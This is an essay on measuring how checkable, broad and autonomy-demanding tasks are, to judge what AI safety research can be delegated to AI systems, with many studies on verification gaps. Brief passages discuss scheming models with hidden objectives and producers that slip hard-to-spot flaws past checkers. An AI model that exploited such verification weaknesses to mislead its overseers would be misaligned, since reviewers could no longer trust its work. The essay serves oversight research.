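# Scoring tasks by checkability, breadth and required autonomy

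## What it means to measure a property of a task

People in AI safety use the checkability, breadth and required autonomy of tasks to decide which ones an AI system could take over. Checkability is how easily, cheaply, quickly and reliably someone can judge whether a proposed result is good. Breadth is the number of distinct knowledge domains that a solution draws on. Required autonomy is the minimum amount of independent action needed to do the task. Scoring any of these properties takes care, and most of the difficulties are familiar to social scientists from measuring things like personality or democracy.

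AI systems could do a good deal of the work in safety research, such as writing code for experiments, building test environments, and reading model outputs for signs of misbehaviour. In the most ambitious plan, described in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, AIs would do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, so they would have to be competent even on messy tasks whose results are hard to check. A more cautious plan uses systems that are deliberately limited to one field, to work that a person watches closely, or to answering questions. The underlying view of AI as a set of services that perform tasks, including the tasks of AI research, appears in a 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. A safety team needs to know how much of its work deliberately limited systems could do.

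Each limit relates to a different property of the task. A system that knows one field will struggle with work that needs five, and a system that only answers questions cannot carry out a long series of actions. Close supervision helps only if the supervisor can tell a good result from a bad one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this last condition as a pair of inequalities: a task is safe to automate if and only if c_A < w and c_H < B, where c_A is the cost of having the AI do the task, c_H is the cost of having a human verify the result, and w and B are the respective ceilings on those costs. The inequalities do not include the cost of specifying the task in full. On this view, a user need not understand how the system reached its answer, as long as checking the answer is cheap enough.

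A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. A language-model agent is a larger program that lets such a model act, for instance by running code or browsing the web. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define AI agents as compound software systems that include one or more AI models and take actions within an environment. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* contrasts agents with image generators and question-answering models, which have a much smaller range of actions.

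Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. When a program can compute the reward, by comparing an answer with an answer key or running code against test cases, no human has to judge each attempt. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to build an environment for this kind of training. If he is right, checkability affects how good AI systems become at a kind of work, as well as how well people can supervise them while they do it.

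### The task as a unit

A task is a piece of work with a stated starting point, a stated deliverable and a standard of success. In *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor*, a taxonomy of work that people share with AI, Doshi and Moore (2025) call the task the atomic unit of that work. The word "atomic" is a little misleading, because tasks have no natural size. The same work can count as one task or as two hundred, and the choice changes the scores.

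Suppose an AI company wants to know whether its next model is scheming, meaning that the model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research programme whose final product is a calibrated estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. One step in such a programme is writing a script that asks a model a fixed set of honesty questions and tabulates the answers. Even rough judgements of checkability, breadth and required autonomy show that the whole project and this single step are very different tasks.

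| Property | Whole project: estimate the probability that the next model is not scheming | One step: write the script for a fixed honesty test |
|---|---|---|
| Checkability | No direct test of the answer before release; reviewers must weigh indirect evidence | Run the script on sample answers with known scores |
| Breadth | Machine learning, statistics, experimental design, theory of how models come to deceive | Programming and a little statistics |
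| Required autonomy | Many experiments, each depending on earlier ones; a release based on a wrong estimate may be impossible to undo | A few edits to files, all easy to undo |

One entry in the table also depends on where the task ends. If the task ends with the estimate, the company can still withdraw it the next day, but it may not have that option if the task includes releasing the model.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, give two reasons for caution about cutting projects into steps and handing over the steps that score well. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear evaluation criteria and answers on which experts reliably agree, from fuzzy tasks, which lack such criteria. The first reason is that steps that look crisp often contain fuzzy decisions. For example, automated red teaming, in which an AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour from a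 model, sounds well defined, but whoever does it must decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct the environment, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results. The second reason is that someone must combine the results of the steps. Several correct results may share an assumption or a method, and a person who treats them as independent will end up too confident.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat the granularity of a request as a separate dimension, because whoever receives a coarse objective may have to break it down further. A manager who splits a project into forty small requests has already done some of the planning the project required. Each request may demand little autonomy, while the project as a whole demands as much as before. Splitting can also change whether the three scores appear to rise and fall together.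 A score is therefore close to meaningless unless the scorer states the unit being scored, such as a single request or the whole project.

Some researchers take their units from O*NET, a database of occupational information sponsored by the US Department of Labor, instead of choosing their own. Version 31.0, dated August 2026 on the project's news page (*What's New?*, 2026), contains 18,838 task statements and a list of 1,016 occupations. Job incumbents and occupational experts supply much of the data. The *Task Statements* file links each task to exactly one occupation and classes it as "core" or "supplemental". Core tasks have a relevance of at least 67% and a mean importance rating of at least 3.0. Using O*NET lets different research teams score the same list. But the file has no column for a starting point or a standard of success, so raters have to supply both to score a task for checkability.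 The database's knowledge ratings also apply to occupations, so using them for a single task would assign it the breadth of a whole job.

### Concepts and indicators

Checkability is a concept that can't be observed directly, so a researcher who wants to score it needs an indicator, something observable that stands in for it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, illustrates the difference with GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. The concept is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the indicator is how often the model's answer exactly matches the correct one. A model that had memorised the answers would score as well as one that worked them out.

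Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a four-level scheme from social science that applies fairly easily to tasks. The top level, the background concept, is the loose family of things people mean when they call work "easy to check". The second, the systematized concept, is an explicit definition, such as the amount of expert labour it takes to reach a verdict on one result. The third, the instrument, is a procedure for measuring that amount, such as recruiting ten reviewers, giving each the same result, timing them and taking the median. The fourth, the measurement, is the resulting number, say 40 minutes.

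The levels are useful mainly for locating a disagreement. The objection that a fast verdict may still be wrong is about the definition, which covers the labour of reaching a verdict but not its accuracy, while the objection that the reviewers were too junior is about the instrument. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would not resolve either objection.

### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if different raters, or the same rater on different days, give the same task the same score. It is valid if it tracks the concept it is meant to measure. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, warn against treating reliability as evidence of validity, since raters can agree with one another while all misreading the concept in the same way. For example, five people rating research reports for checkability might all give high marks to the reports with clear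 prose and tidy charts. They would agree perfectly, but they would have rated readability, and a well-written report may be very hard to check.

Disagreement between raters also needs interpretation, because different causes call for different remedies. Harvey and colleagues list five causes: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator. If two raters differ on how much autonomy it takes to "investigate an anomaly in the training run", the problem is probably the description, which leaves open whether the investigator may restart the run. Clarifying it will help more than adding a third rater, who would also have to guess. If they differ because the description contains too little information for anyone to judge, the raters should leave the score blank.

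Scores can also change over time because the property being measured has changed. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) defines test–retest reliability as the extent to which measurements taken at different times stay the same, assuming the underlying quantity has not changed, and adds that an apparent failure may come from a change in that quantity. Checkability often changes this way. Wei points out that people can make a problem easier to verify by doing some work in advance, such as writing test cases with ample coverage. If an engineer spends two weeks on a test suite, a coding task that was correctly scored low in March may deserve a high score in April.

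Validity is harder to establish because there is usually no true value to compare with, so researchers look for indirect evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic kinds. Convergent validity means that different measures of one concept, such as several tests of mathematical reasoning, agree to some degree. Discriminant validity means that the measures also separate the concept from related ones. Discriminant validity is the greater concern for task scores, since a hard task tends to feel hard in every respect. A rater who finds a task intimidating may mark it as uncheckable, broad and demanding of autonomy, in which case all three scores would reflect a single impression. Wallach and colleagues add that validity depends on context, so an instrument that works for one purpose and population needs to be re-examined before it is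 used for another. For example, a checkability scale validated on programming exercises would need to be validated again for safety research.

### Demand, capability and permission

"Autonomy" causes more confusion than the other two terms because writers use it for at least three things. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way to classify or measure an agent's autonomy. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) surveys the attempts. Some researchers use the demands of tasks to find out what a system can do, testing it on tasks that take humans minutes, hours, days or months. Others describe the arrangement between a system and its operators, grading human oversight by whether a person is in the loop, on the loop or off it.

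It helps to distinguish what a task demands from what a system can do and what its operators allow it to do. Cleaning up a company's customer database, for example, might demand thirty commands, each depending on the one before, and a few of them might permanently delete records. An agent might be capable of completing such jobs nine times out of ten, and the company might permit deletions only when an employee approves each one. Any of these can change while the others stay fixed. A better model raises the capability, and a manager can withdraw the permission, but the job still takes thirty commands.

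*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) is the clearest attempt to separate demand from capability. It draws up one profile for the demands of benchmarks and another for the abilities of language models. *Scales++* (2025) takes the same approach and uses a language model to rate each test item from 0 to 5 on dimensions such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science.

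*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework, developed at ExxonMobil, that gives each system a capability level and a separate allowed level. The company may not authorise a system to operate above its capability level. The framework is modelled on an ordinary workplace, where a person may be able to do a job alone but still need a signature first. Feng and colleagues make the same distinction from the designer's side. They describe how one agent, with a fixed model and fixed tools, could handle the same request at five levels of autonomy. The request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and calls on the agent for help, and at the highest, the user only observes.

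Required autonomy should be a property of the work, whoever does it. If it instead depended on whether a user could step in, as in that example, then perhaps no task would require any autonomy. In the database job, someone has to take thirty actions and choose each in light of the last. The agent's permissions determine how many of those actions it takes before a person looks. Capability tests alone cannot determine that number, yet *Defining AI Agents* (2026) observes that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

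What a task demands rarely depends on the task alone. Checkability depends on who checks and with what tools. Whether an action is reversible depends on the environment. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's change to a source-control repository as reversible, but an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process as irreversible. To be usable, a score therefore has to specify these conditions.

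### The indicators

Checkability has three indicators. The generator–verifier gap is how much results improve when a verifier selects among a system's outputs, compared with using them unselected. Verification cost is the labour, money or computation needed to reach a verdict on one result. Verification latency is the time between a finished result and a trustworthy verdict on it. Cost and latency don't always rise together. In Wei's example, a new diet takes a moment to propose and years to test, but some of those years may require little labour.

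The usual indicator of breadth is a count of the knowledge domains a task involves, sometimes weighted by a stated rule. The count depends heavily on the list of domains, since "biology" is one field on a short list and a dozen on a long one.

Required autonomy has two indicators. Sequence length is the number of dependent actions from a task's start to its result, or the working time those actions would take a person. Reversibility is whether someone can undo an action's effects, and how much time, effort and money that would take. Sequence length does not determine reversibility, since a month of drafting can be harmless while a single command can erase an archive.

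Together the scores form a task profile. Tomašev and colleagues likewise list verifiability, duration and reversibility separately among eleven characteristics of a task. If the scores were added into a total, a low-risk score on one property could cancel a dangerous score on another, although a total would be convenient for ranking. An action that is easy to check but impossible to undo might get the same total as one that is hard to check but easy to undo, even though only the first must be checked before anyone acts.

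## Checkability as the gap between producing and verifying

A Sudoku puzzle can take a long time to solve because the solver has to try many candidates, but a completed grid is easy to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei calls this difference an asymmetry of verification and gives examples of how it varies between tasks. Building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but a layperson can quickly see whether it works. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much effort to check as to do, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and many scientific hypotheses are easier to propose than to test.

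An answer key or test suite can make a task much easier to check, but it takes work to prepare and sometimes helps only partly. Wei gives the example of asking someone to name a Dutch soccer player. With a list of famous players, a checker could confirm many answers immediately, but would still have to look up anyone who wasn't on it.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five criteria:

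- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: a checker can verify a solution in a few seconds.
- Scale: a checker can verify many solutions at the same time.
- Low noise: the verdict closely tracks the actual quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: a checker can rank solutions by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

One problem that meets all five is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of unit size.

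None of the criteria concerns how hard the task is to do. Adding two 900-digit numbers meets at least the first four, since a computer can check the sum instantly, even though checking is no easier than adding. The essay therefore contains two ideas of checkability, which suit different purposes. A supervisor deciding whether to use a result needs a check that is accurate and takes little effort, however hard the work was. A developer who plans to generate many results and keep the good ones needs a checker that can improve on the generator's unaided results. Both kinds of checkability also depend on the standard of success. For example, a layperson can see whether photos load on a website, but not whether the site leaks passwords.

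### Whether verification is easier in general

People often defend the idea that checking is easier than doing by analogy to NP, which is roughly the class of computational problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are very hard to solve. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that NP, by definition, includes only problems whose solutions are easy to verify. The analogy therefore supports only the much weaker claim that verification is easier than generation for problems of that kind.

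He then gives a counterexample in which generation is easy but verification is impossible in the general case. Writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, is trivial, since a single instruction to print a word will do. But no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

One reply under the post compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Making a twelve-inch pile is easy, but checking whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take very precise instruments. The person who asked can avoid that measurement by requesting a taller pile, just as someone who asks for a program can send back any that doesn't obviously halt.

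Other commenters objected to how "verify" was used. In the theory of NP, a verifier checks a proof that comes with the answer, and Wentworth's example leaves the proof out. For example, multiplying two large primes to produce a semiprime is easy, but someone who receives only the product may have to factor it to confirm that it is a semiprime, which can be extremely hard. If the producer also supplies the two primes, the check takes one multiplication and two tests of whether a number is prime, all of which are fast. One commenter added that for a fixed yes-or-no problem, with a free choice of what counts as a proof, verifying can't be harder than generating, because the verifier can run the generator's procedure. This result is of little use to a supervisor who couldn't do the work.

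Asking again also assumes that the checker recognises an unclear case. The reply in the discussion was that verification becomes hard when there is an adversary, even an implicit one. An adversary looks for results that seem obviously fine but aren't, so the checker won't think to send them back. Software security is the standard example, because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to inspect everything. Those who think verification is easy answered that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once it is pointed out, and that AI systems could point flaws out. But confirming flaws one at a time doesn't establish that none remain. And if some flaws were hard to recognise even when pointed out, people would seldom know of them, so the shortage of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare.

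One commenter observed that most website operators don't let users enter raw HTML, the code web pages are written in, because it is hard to verify that a given piece is harmless. They accept a simpler format instead, whose harmlessness is much easier to ensure.

I think the halting example refutes the general claim, but it has less force against delegation, because people who delegate work can set conditions on what they will accept, such as demanding a proof, requiring a restricted format or refusing anything unclear. These conditions work well when the producer is trying to help and the claim is that something exists, such as a flaw or a solution. They work less well for claims of absence, such as "this code has no security holes" or "this model has no hidden objective", particularly if the producer has a reason to mislead. A checkability score should therefore state what evidence comes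 with the deliverable and whether the checker can trust the producer. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces a large part of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to whether verifying solutions is generally easy. If it is, delegation is broadly viable.

### Measuring the gap by selection

Experimenters can avoid the general question by measuring the generator–verifier gap for particular systems. This gap is how much a verifier improves on a generator's answers by selecting among them.

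An early version came from OpenAI. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, wanted to compare how well a model produces answers, how well it tells good answers from poor ones, and how well it explains in words what is wrong with an answer. They put all three abilities on one scale:

- G is the average quality of a single answer.
- D is the average quality of the best of N answers, where the model's own quality score picks the best.
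- C is the average quality of the best of N answers, where the severity of the model's written criticisms picks the best, as judged by a person.

The gaps are then GD = D − G, GC = C − G, and CD = D − C. The main experiments used N = 2. One measure of quality was how often an answer beats an ordinary answer from the same model. On that measure, G is always 0.5, and even perfect selection from two answers can't raise D or C above 0.75.

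GD and GC were consistently positive, except where the model couldn't do the task at all. CD was positive for summarising passages and for 3-SAT, the puzzle of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, but negative for adding six-digit numbers and for reading comprehension. So the models were better at picking the better of two summaries than at explaining what was wrong with the worse one. A person who relies on a model's explanations to check its work can use only GC, which is smaller than GD when CD is positive.

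The quality of the summaries was hard to measure because the standard was human judgement. In a related experiment, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Other people found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's criticisms. If the judges miss that many flaws, the measured gap will not reflect some of them.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave a more general formula. Let J(f) be the average score of the answers from a generator f. A verifier g rates each answer, and the experimenter gives more weight to the highly rated ones or drops everything below a threshold. If f[g] stands for the answers after this selection, then

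gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f).

A generator that is already right 99% of the time can have a gap of at most 0.01, however good the verifier is. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap. For each question they divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible, and then they average over the questions:

relative gap = average of (score after selection − score before) / (maximum score − score before).

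For each question, they sampled 128 answers and had a model rate each answer once. In most experiments, the same model generated and verified the answers. On 3,610 trivia questions, selecting answers by these ratings improved accuracy by less than one percentage point for models of every size, although the largest model answered 41% of the questions correctly. Their explanation is that a model either learned a fact in training or didn't, so rechecking its own answer adds little.

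Their Sudoku results were less expected. Sudoku in its general form is hard to solve and easy to check, though the experiment used easy four-by-four grids. In one family of models, the version with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) solved 9% of the puzzles, and selection raised that by 17 percentage points. The three smaller versions gained almost nothing, so someone who tested only those would have misjudged the task. Song and colleagues suspect that most models had seen worked checks of mathematics during training but not of Sudoku. Evidently, a model may not benefit from selection even when a task is mathematically easier to check than to solve.

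The gap also depended on how the experimenters asked for the verdict. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, it was 5.3 points when they used the probability that the model gave to the word "Correct", but 1.3 points when the model reasoned in writing before giving a yes-or-no verdict. When they paired different generators and verifiers, the gap grew with the verifier's strength and shrank with the generator's. When they trained models repeatedly on their own selected answers to a set of mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, although the problems had not changed.

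### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, extended these comparisons to 37 open models from seven families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Their measure, verifier gain, applies to rejection sampling, in which a generator keeps producing answers to a problem until the verifier accepts one:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy.

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and solver accuracy is the share of all the generator's answers that are correct.

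Three of the nine benchmarks consisted of synthetic problems: Sudoku, 3-SAT and matrix multiplication. Two contained school mathematics: GSM8K and the AIME, a competition for high-school students. The other four relied mostly on knowledge: CSQA on common sense, GPQA on graduate-level science, and the science and social-science parts of the exam-style benchmark MMLU.

Sudoku, 3-SAT, GSM8K and the AIME were the most verifiable. On these four, verifiers were more accurate relative to solvers, and the gains were higher whether a model checked its own answers, those of a related model or those of an unrelated one. Checking a Sudoku or 3-SAT solution is known to take far less computation than finding one. Matrix multiplication has no comparable shortcut for checking, and its gains were lower. Lu and colleagues argue that checking an answer on the knowledge benchmarks takes essentially the same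 knowledge as producing it.

The gains also depended on the verifier. They were smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when it checked those of a model from the same family, and largest across families. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the generator's solutions resembled their own, which Lu and colleagues liken to people's tendency to favour their own reasoning. The newer models also showed more signs of checking their work while solving, in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek models, against 1–2% for two older families. If a generator has already corrected the mistakes it can recognise, asking it to check again should achieve little, and the small measured gap would then reflect how the generator solves problems as much as the task itself.

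A worked example shows how strongly verifier gain depends on the generator. Let p be the generator's accuracy, t the verifier's true-positive rate (the share of correct answers that it accepts) and f its false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that it accepts). The precision is then

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose that t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, and that two generators each produce 1,000 answers to the same kind of problem.

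| | Weaker generator (p = 0.4) | Stronger generator (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 360 | 810 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 120 | 20 |
| Accuracy among accepted answers | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Verifier gain | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Gain as a share of the largest possible gain | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy of the verifier's verdicts on all answers | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The task and the verifier are the same in both columns, but the gain is more than four times as large for the weaker generator, so the gap can't be a property of the task alone. Dividing each gain by the largest possible gain, in the spirit of Song and colleagues' relative gap, still gives a result that depends on the generator, but now the stronger one appears to benefit more. With these values of t and f, the gain peaks at about 0.36 when the generator is right roughly a third of the time, and falls towards zero for generators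 that are almost always wrong or almost always right.

Lu and colleagues tested their measure by running rejection sampling on 144 pairs of models, with a limit on the number of attempts. The correlation between predicted and actual gains strengthened considerably as the limit rose from three to ten. Even with a strong correlation, the predicted gains can be the wrong size, because the formula ignores differences in difficulty between problems. Suppose a generator always solves half the problems in a set and never solves the other half. With t and f as above, 82% of all accepted answers would be correct, for a predicted gain of 0.32. But rejection sampling would leave the accuracy at 0.5, because repeated attempts at a problem the generator can't solve only produce wrong answers, and the verifier eventually accepts one. Lu and colleagues assume that the generator has some chance of success,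 but a tiny chance has almost the same effect as none. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the selection separately to each question.

### How problems and generators change the verifier

The example above held t and f constant, but both rates vary in real verifiers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined how they change. They used 12 benchmarks, with 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language. Fourteen open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o each served as both generator and verifier. They sampled 64 answers from every model to every problem and had each verifier judge eight of them, half correct and half wrong where possible.

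They defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. As problems became easier, verifiers accepted more of the correct answers, but their success at rejecting wrong ones showed no clear trend. Case studies suggested that verifiers tended to work out their own solution and compare it with the given one, so on hard problems they were more likely to make a mistake themselves and then reject a correct answer. A verifier that works this way solves the problem again and gains little from any shortcut the task offers.

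The generator's strength mainly affected how often errors were detected. On mathematics, one large verifier rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one, so f in the example's notation rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Wrong answers from weak generators often contained contradictions, while those from strong generators followed consistently from an early mistake to a tidy conclusion. If t stays at 0.9, the gain is 0.25 for a generator with p = 0.4 and f = 0.32, and less than 0.01 for one with p = 0.9 and f = 0.83. The table therefore understates how much the gain can shrink as generators improve.

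A better verifier didn't always help. On problems of medium difficulty, verification improved steadily with the verifier's own ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at a balanced accuracy of about 0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on correct and on wrong answers, so guessing scores 0.5. Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with a much smaller verifier, and found that both brought similarly small gains on very easy problems, on very hard ones and with strong generators.

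Selection can nevertheless make up for a weak generator. On one band of fairly easy mathematics problems, a 9-billion-parameter model trailed a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family by 10.3 percentage points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points. All these systems are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the figures may no longer hold, but the formula for precision doesn't depend on the models used.

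### Why the studies reach different conclusions

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a 2026 ICLR paper, reports that language models are often less accurate at verifying solutions than at solving the same tasks. The finding covers multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. Models were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting incorrect ones, and they missed small errors in nearly correct solutions. They did better when given explicit evaluation criteria.

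This result can be consistent with the studies that found positive gains. In the right-hand column of the table, the verifier's verdicts are correct 89% of the time and the generator's answers 90% of the time, so by that comparison verifying is slightly harder than solving. Yet the same verifier raises the accuracy of the accepted answers to 98%, because its mistakes are mostly rejections of correct answers, and the generator can easily supply more correct answers. Whether verification is "easier" here depends on whether the researcher compares the two accuracies or measures how much selection improves the accuracy of the answers.

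Studies disagree more sharply about factual questions. Song and colleagues found almost no gap and Lu and colleagues found low gains, but *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) reports large gaps. It distinguishes factual gaps from computational gaps, like that of Sudoku, and from aesthetic gaps, where someone can recognise good prose without being able to write it. To control what the models knew, the researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it, and in most cases the gap then closed with more training. When the researchers continued training on unrelated material, the models' ability to produce the facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more gradually.

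They also tested commercial models on real facts. When asked for the final score of a basketball game from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When the question included a score, the model accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time, for an average of 84%. Comparing 84% with 50% slightly overstates the advantage of verifying, since guessing yes or no is right half the time and guessing a score almost never is. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the accuracy of always giving the more likely verdict. The gap between producing and verifying also depended on how well the training data covered a fact. Models could neither produce nor verify obscure facts, such as old lottery numbers, and could do both for well-covered facts. The gap was widest for facts with coverage between those extremes.

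The results disagree mainly because the candidate answers came from different sources. Song and colleagues had the models check their own answers. If a model believes a false answer, it will probably both produce it and accept it, and if the correct answer never comes up, the model has no chance to recognise it. Davidson and colleagues put the correct answer in the question, which supplied what the model had failed to recall. A person who can't remember a name but picks it out of a list has the same advantage. Both results could therefore hold for the same model and the same fact. Davidson's result is more relevant when a user brings a candidate answer, and Song's when a developer wants a system to filter its own work.

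The choice of wrong candidates matters just as much. Davidson and colleagues point out that rejecting "Banana" as the capital of France is much easier than rejecting "London". In a test on American music charts, models rejected a random top-ten song for a given position more readily than the song that had held that position a week earlier or later. An experimenter who wrote only absurd wrong answers could make almost any task look easy to verify.

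### Using a gap to compare tasks

Suppose a safety team wants to know whether code for experiments is more checkable than summaries of the results. The team could measure the gap between producing and verifying for each task, but comparing the two gaps would mean little unless it held several conditions fixed.

The generator has to be the same for both tasks, including its version and instructions, because a stronger one tends to make fewer mistakes, and its mistakes tend to be harder to detect. The verifier also has to be the same, including its tools, written criteria and the way it gives a verdict. If one task has a test suite and the other has only a model's opinion, the team is comparing those aids as well as the tasks. The team may want that comparison, but it should say so. Wrong answers for both tasks should come from the same source, preferably the generator the team intends to use.

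The limit on attempts is easy to overlook because verifier gain assumes there is none. If a generator is right 1% of the time, and a verifier accepts half the correct answers and no wrong ones, the formula gives a gain of 0.99, because every accepted answer is correct. But the verifier accepts only about one answer in 200, so with a limit of ten attempts it will usually accept none. If the generator then submits its last attempt, the gain is about 0.04. A team limited to ten attempts should therefore measure the gap with that limit in place.

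The format of the answers also has to match. A multiple-choice question, a number and a full proof give the verifier different amounts to inspect, and a proof can reach the correct final answer through a faulty step. For *Hard2Verify* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended mathematics, annotators spent more than 500 hours marking the individual steps of answers from leading models. Verifiers then had to judge each step or find the first error. *Hard2Verify* tested 29 verifiers, and most of the open ones did worse than the closed commercial ones. Format can also distort the generator's score. Song and colleagues found that some models improved after training partly because they had learned to put their answers in the required form.

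Even with all of this fixed, the same generator will usually be more accurate on one task than on the other. Suppose it is right 40% of the time on the summaries and 90% of the time on the code. Suppose also that the verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers on both tasks, 20% of the wrong summaries and 10% of the wrong code. The gain is 0.35 for the summaries and 0.09 for the code, even though the verifier is better at judging the code. So the team should report p, t and f separately alongside the gain. It can then use the formula to estimate each gain at a common value of p, but the estimate will be rough because f tends to rise as generators improve.

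All of these calculations also require knowing which answers were correct. A program can determine that for Sudoku, and GSM8K has an answer key. Nobody has correct answers for the probability that a new model is scheming, so the team can't calculate p, t or f for that task. It could measure the gap on a substitute, such as models that researchers have trained to deceive, but it would then have to argue that errors on the substitute resemble those on the real task.

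## Checkability as cost and delay

The time spent reviewing work and the delay before a verdict are easier to measure than the generator–verifier gap, because a team can record both even if it has no answer key. The team still needs some evidence that the verdicts are right.

Doshi and Moore point out that a check may cover the output, the process behind it, or both, and the time and effort of verification depend on which. One of their examples is code that simulates how a market clears. The code may run without errors, but someone still has to read it to see whether it makes the right assumptions about the market. A team that timed only the test run would underestimate the work involved.

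The cost ratio is the cost of checking a result divided by the cost of producing it. mochenyang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, calls verification cheap when it costs less than solving the problem, as when someone clicks a link to see whether the page exists. Checking takes more work when a model extracts one number from a particular table in each of a million PDFs. To check a number, a person has to open the file and find the table, just as they would to extract it themselves, so the ratio is about 1. Each check might take only a minute, but checking everything would take one person about eight years of full-time work. Checking a random sample of a thousand would take two days and give a good estimate of the error rate. It wouldn't show which of the unchecked numbers were wrong, so sampling is more useful to someone who wants an average than to someone who wants to look up individual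 figures.

The ratio also depends on whose production cost is the denominator. If AI labour gets cheaper, the ratio of checking cost to the AI's cost rises even though checking is no more expensive. The cost of having a person do the work is a more useful denominator for deciding whether to delegate.

A low-cost check is of little use if its verdict is often wrong or incomplete. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers. A panel of three AI reviewers flagged 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel flagged, but made only 46.3% of the same specific criticisms. The AI reviewers also repeated one another far more than the human reviewers did, so a second and third AI review add less than one might expect. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the AAAI-26 conference, where 53.9% of survey respondents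 found the AI reviews useful and 49.4% agreed that the reviews overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Such reviews can provide criticism at low cost even when their verdicts are unreliable.

### How long review takes

Measured review times are scarce. One small set comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) took five real issues (requests for a fix or an improvement) from one of METR's own code repositories and made them into six tasks, because one issue contained two unrelated jobs. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, three models from 2024, attempted the tasks. The staff who maintain the repository had solved the same tasks in 5 to 235 minutes. People then scored the models' submissions from 0 (needs fundamental rework) to 1 (ready to use).

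Maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to score a submission, and outside contractors took 8. Scores from different maintainers correlated at 88–91%, compared with only 50–60% for contractors. Maintainers were presumably faster and more consistent because they already knew the code. Every issue took less time to score than to complete.

The cost ratios give the opposite impression. On the four tasks that both groups attempted, maintainers took 5 to 20 minutes and contractors 69 to 113. Dividing the average review times by these figures gives ratios of 0.18 to 0.7 for maintainers and 0.07 to 0.12 for contractors. The contractors' ratio is lower only because they took so long to do the work themselves. (These ratios are rough, since easier issues were generally much quicker to score than the average.)

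Expert reviewers also cost more per hour. In the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, experience shortens verification, but each verdict becomes more expensive if wages rise faster than speed. Given METR's review times, a maintainer's review is cheaper than a contractor's as long as the maintainer earns less than about 2.3 times the contractor's wage, before counting the maintainer's greater consistency.

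Six tasks from one repository can't establish a typical review time. Newer models may also submit longer changes with subtler mistakes, which would take longer to review.

### When delegation saves time

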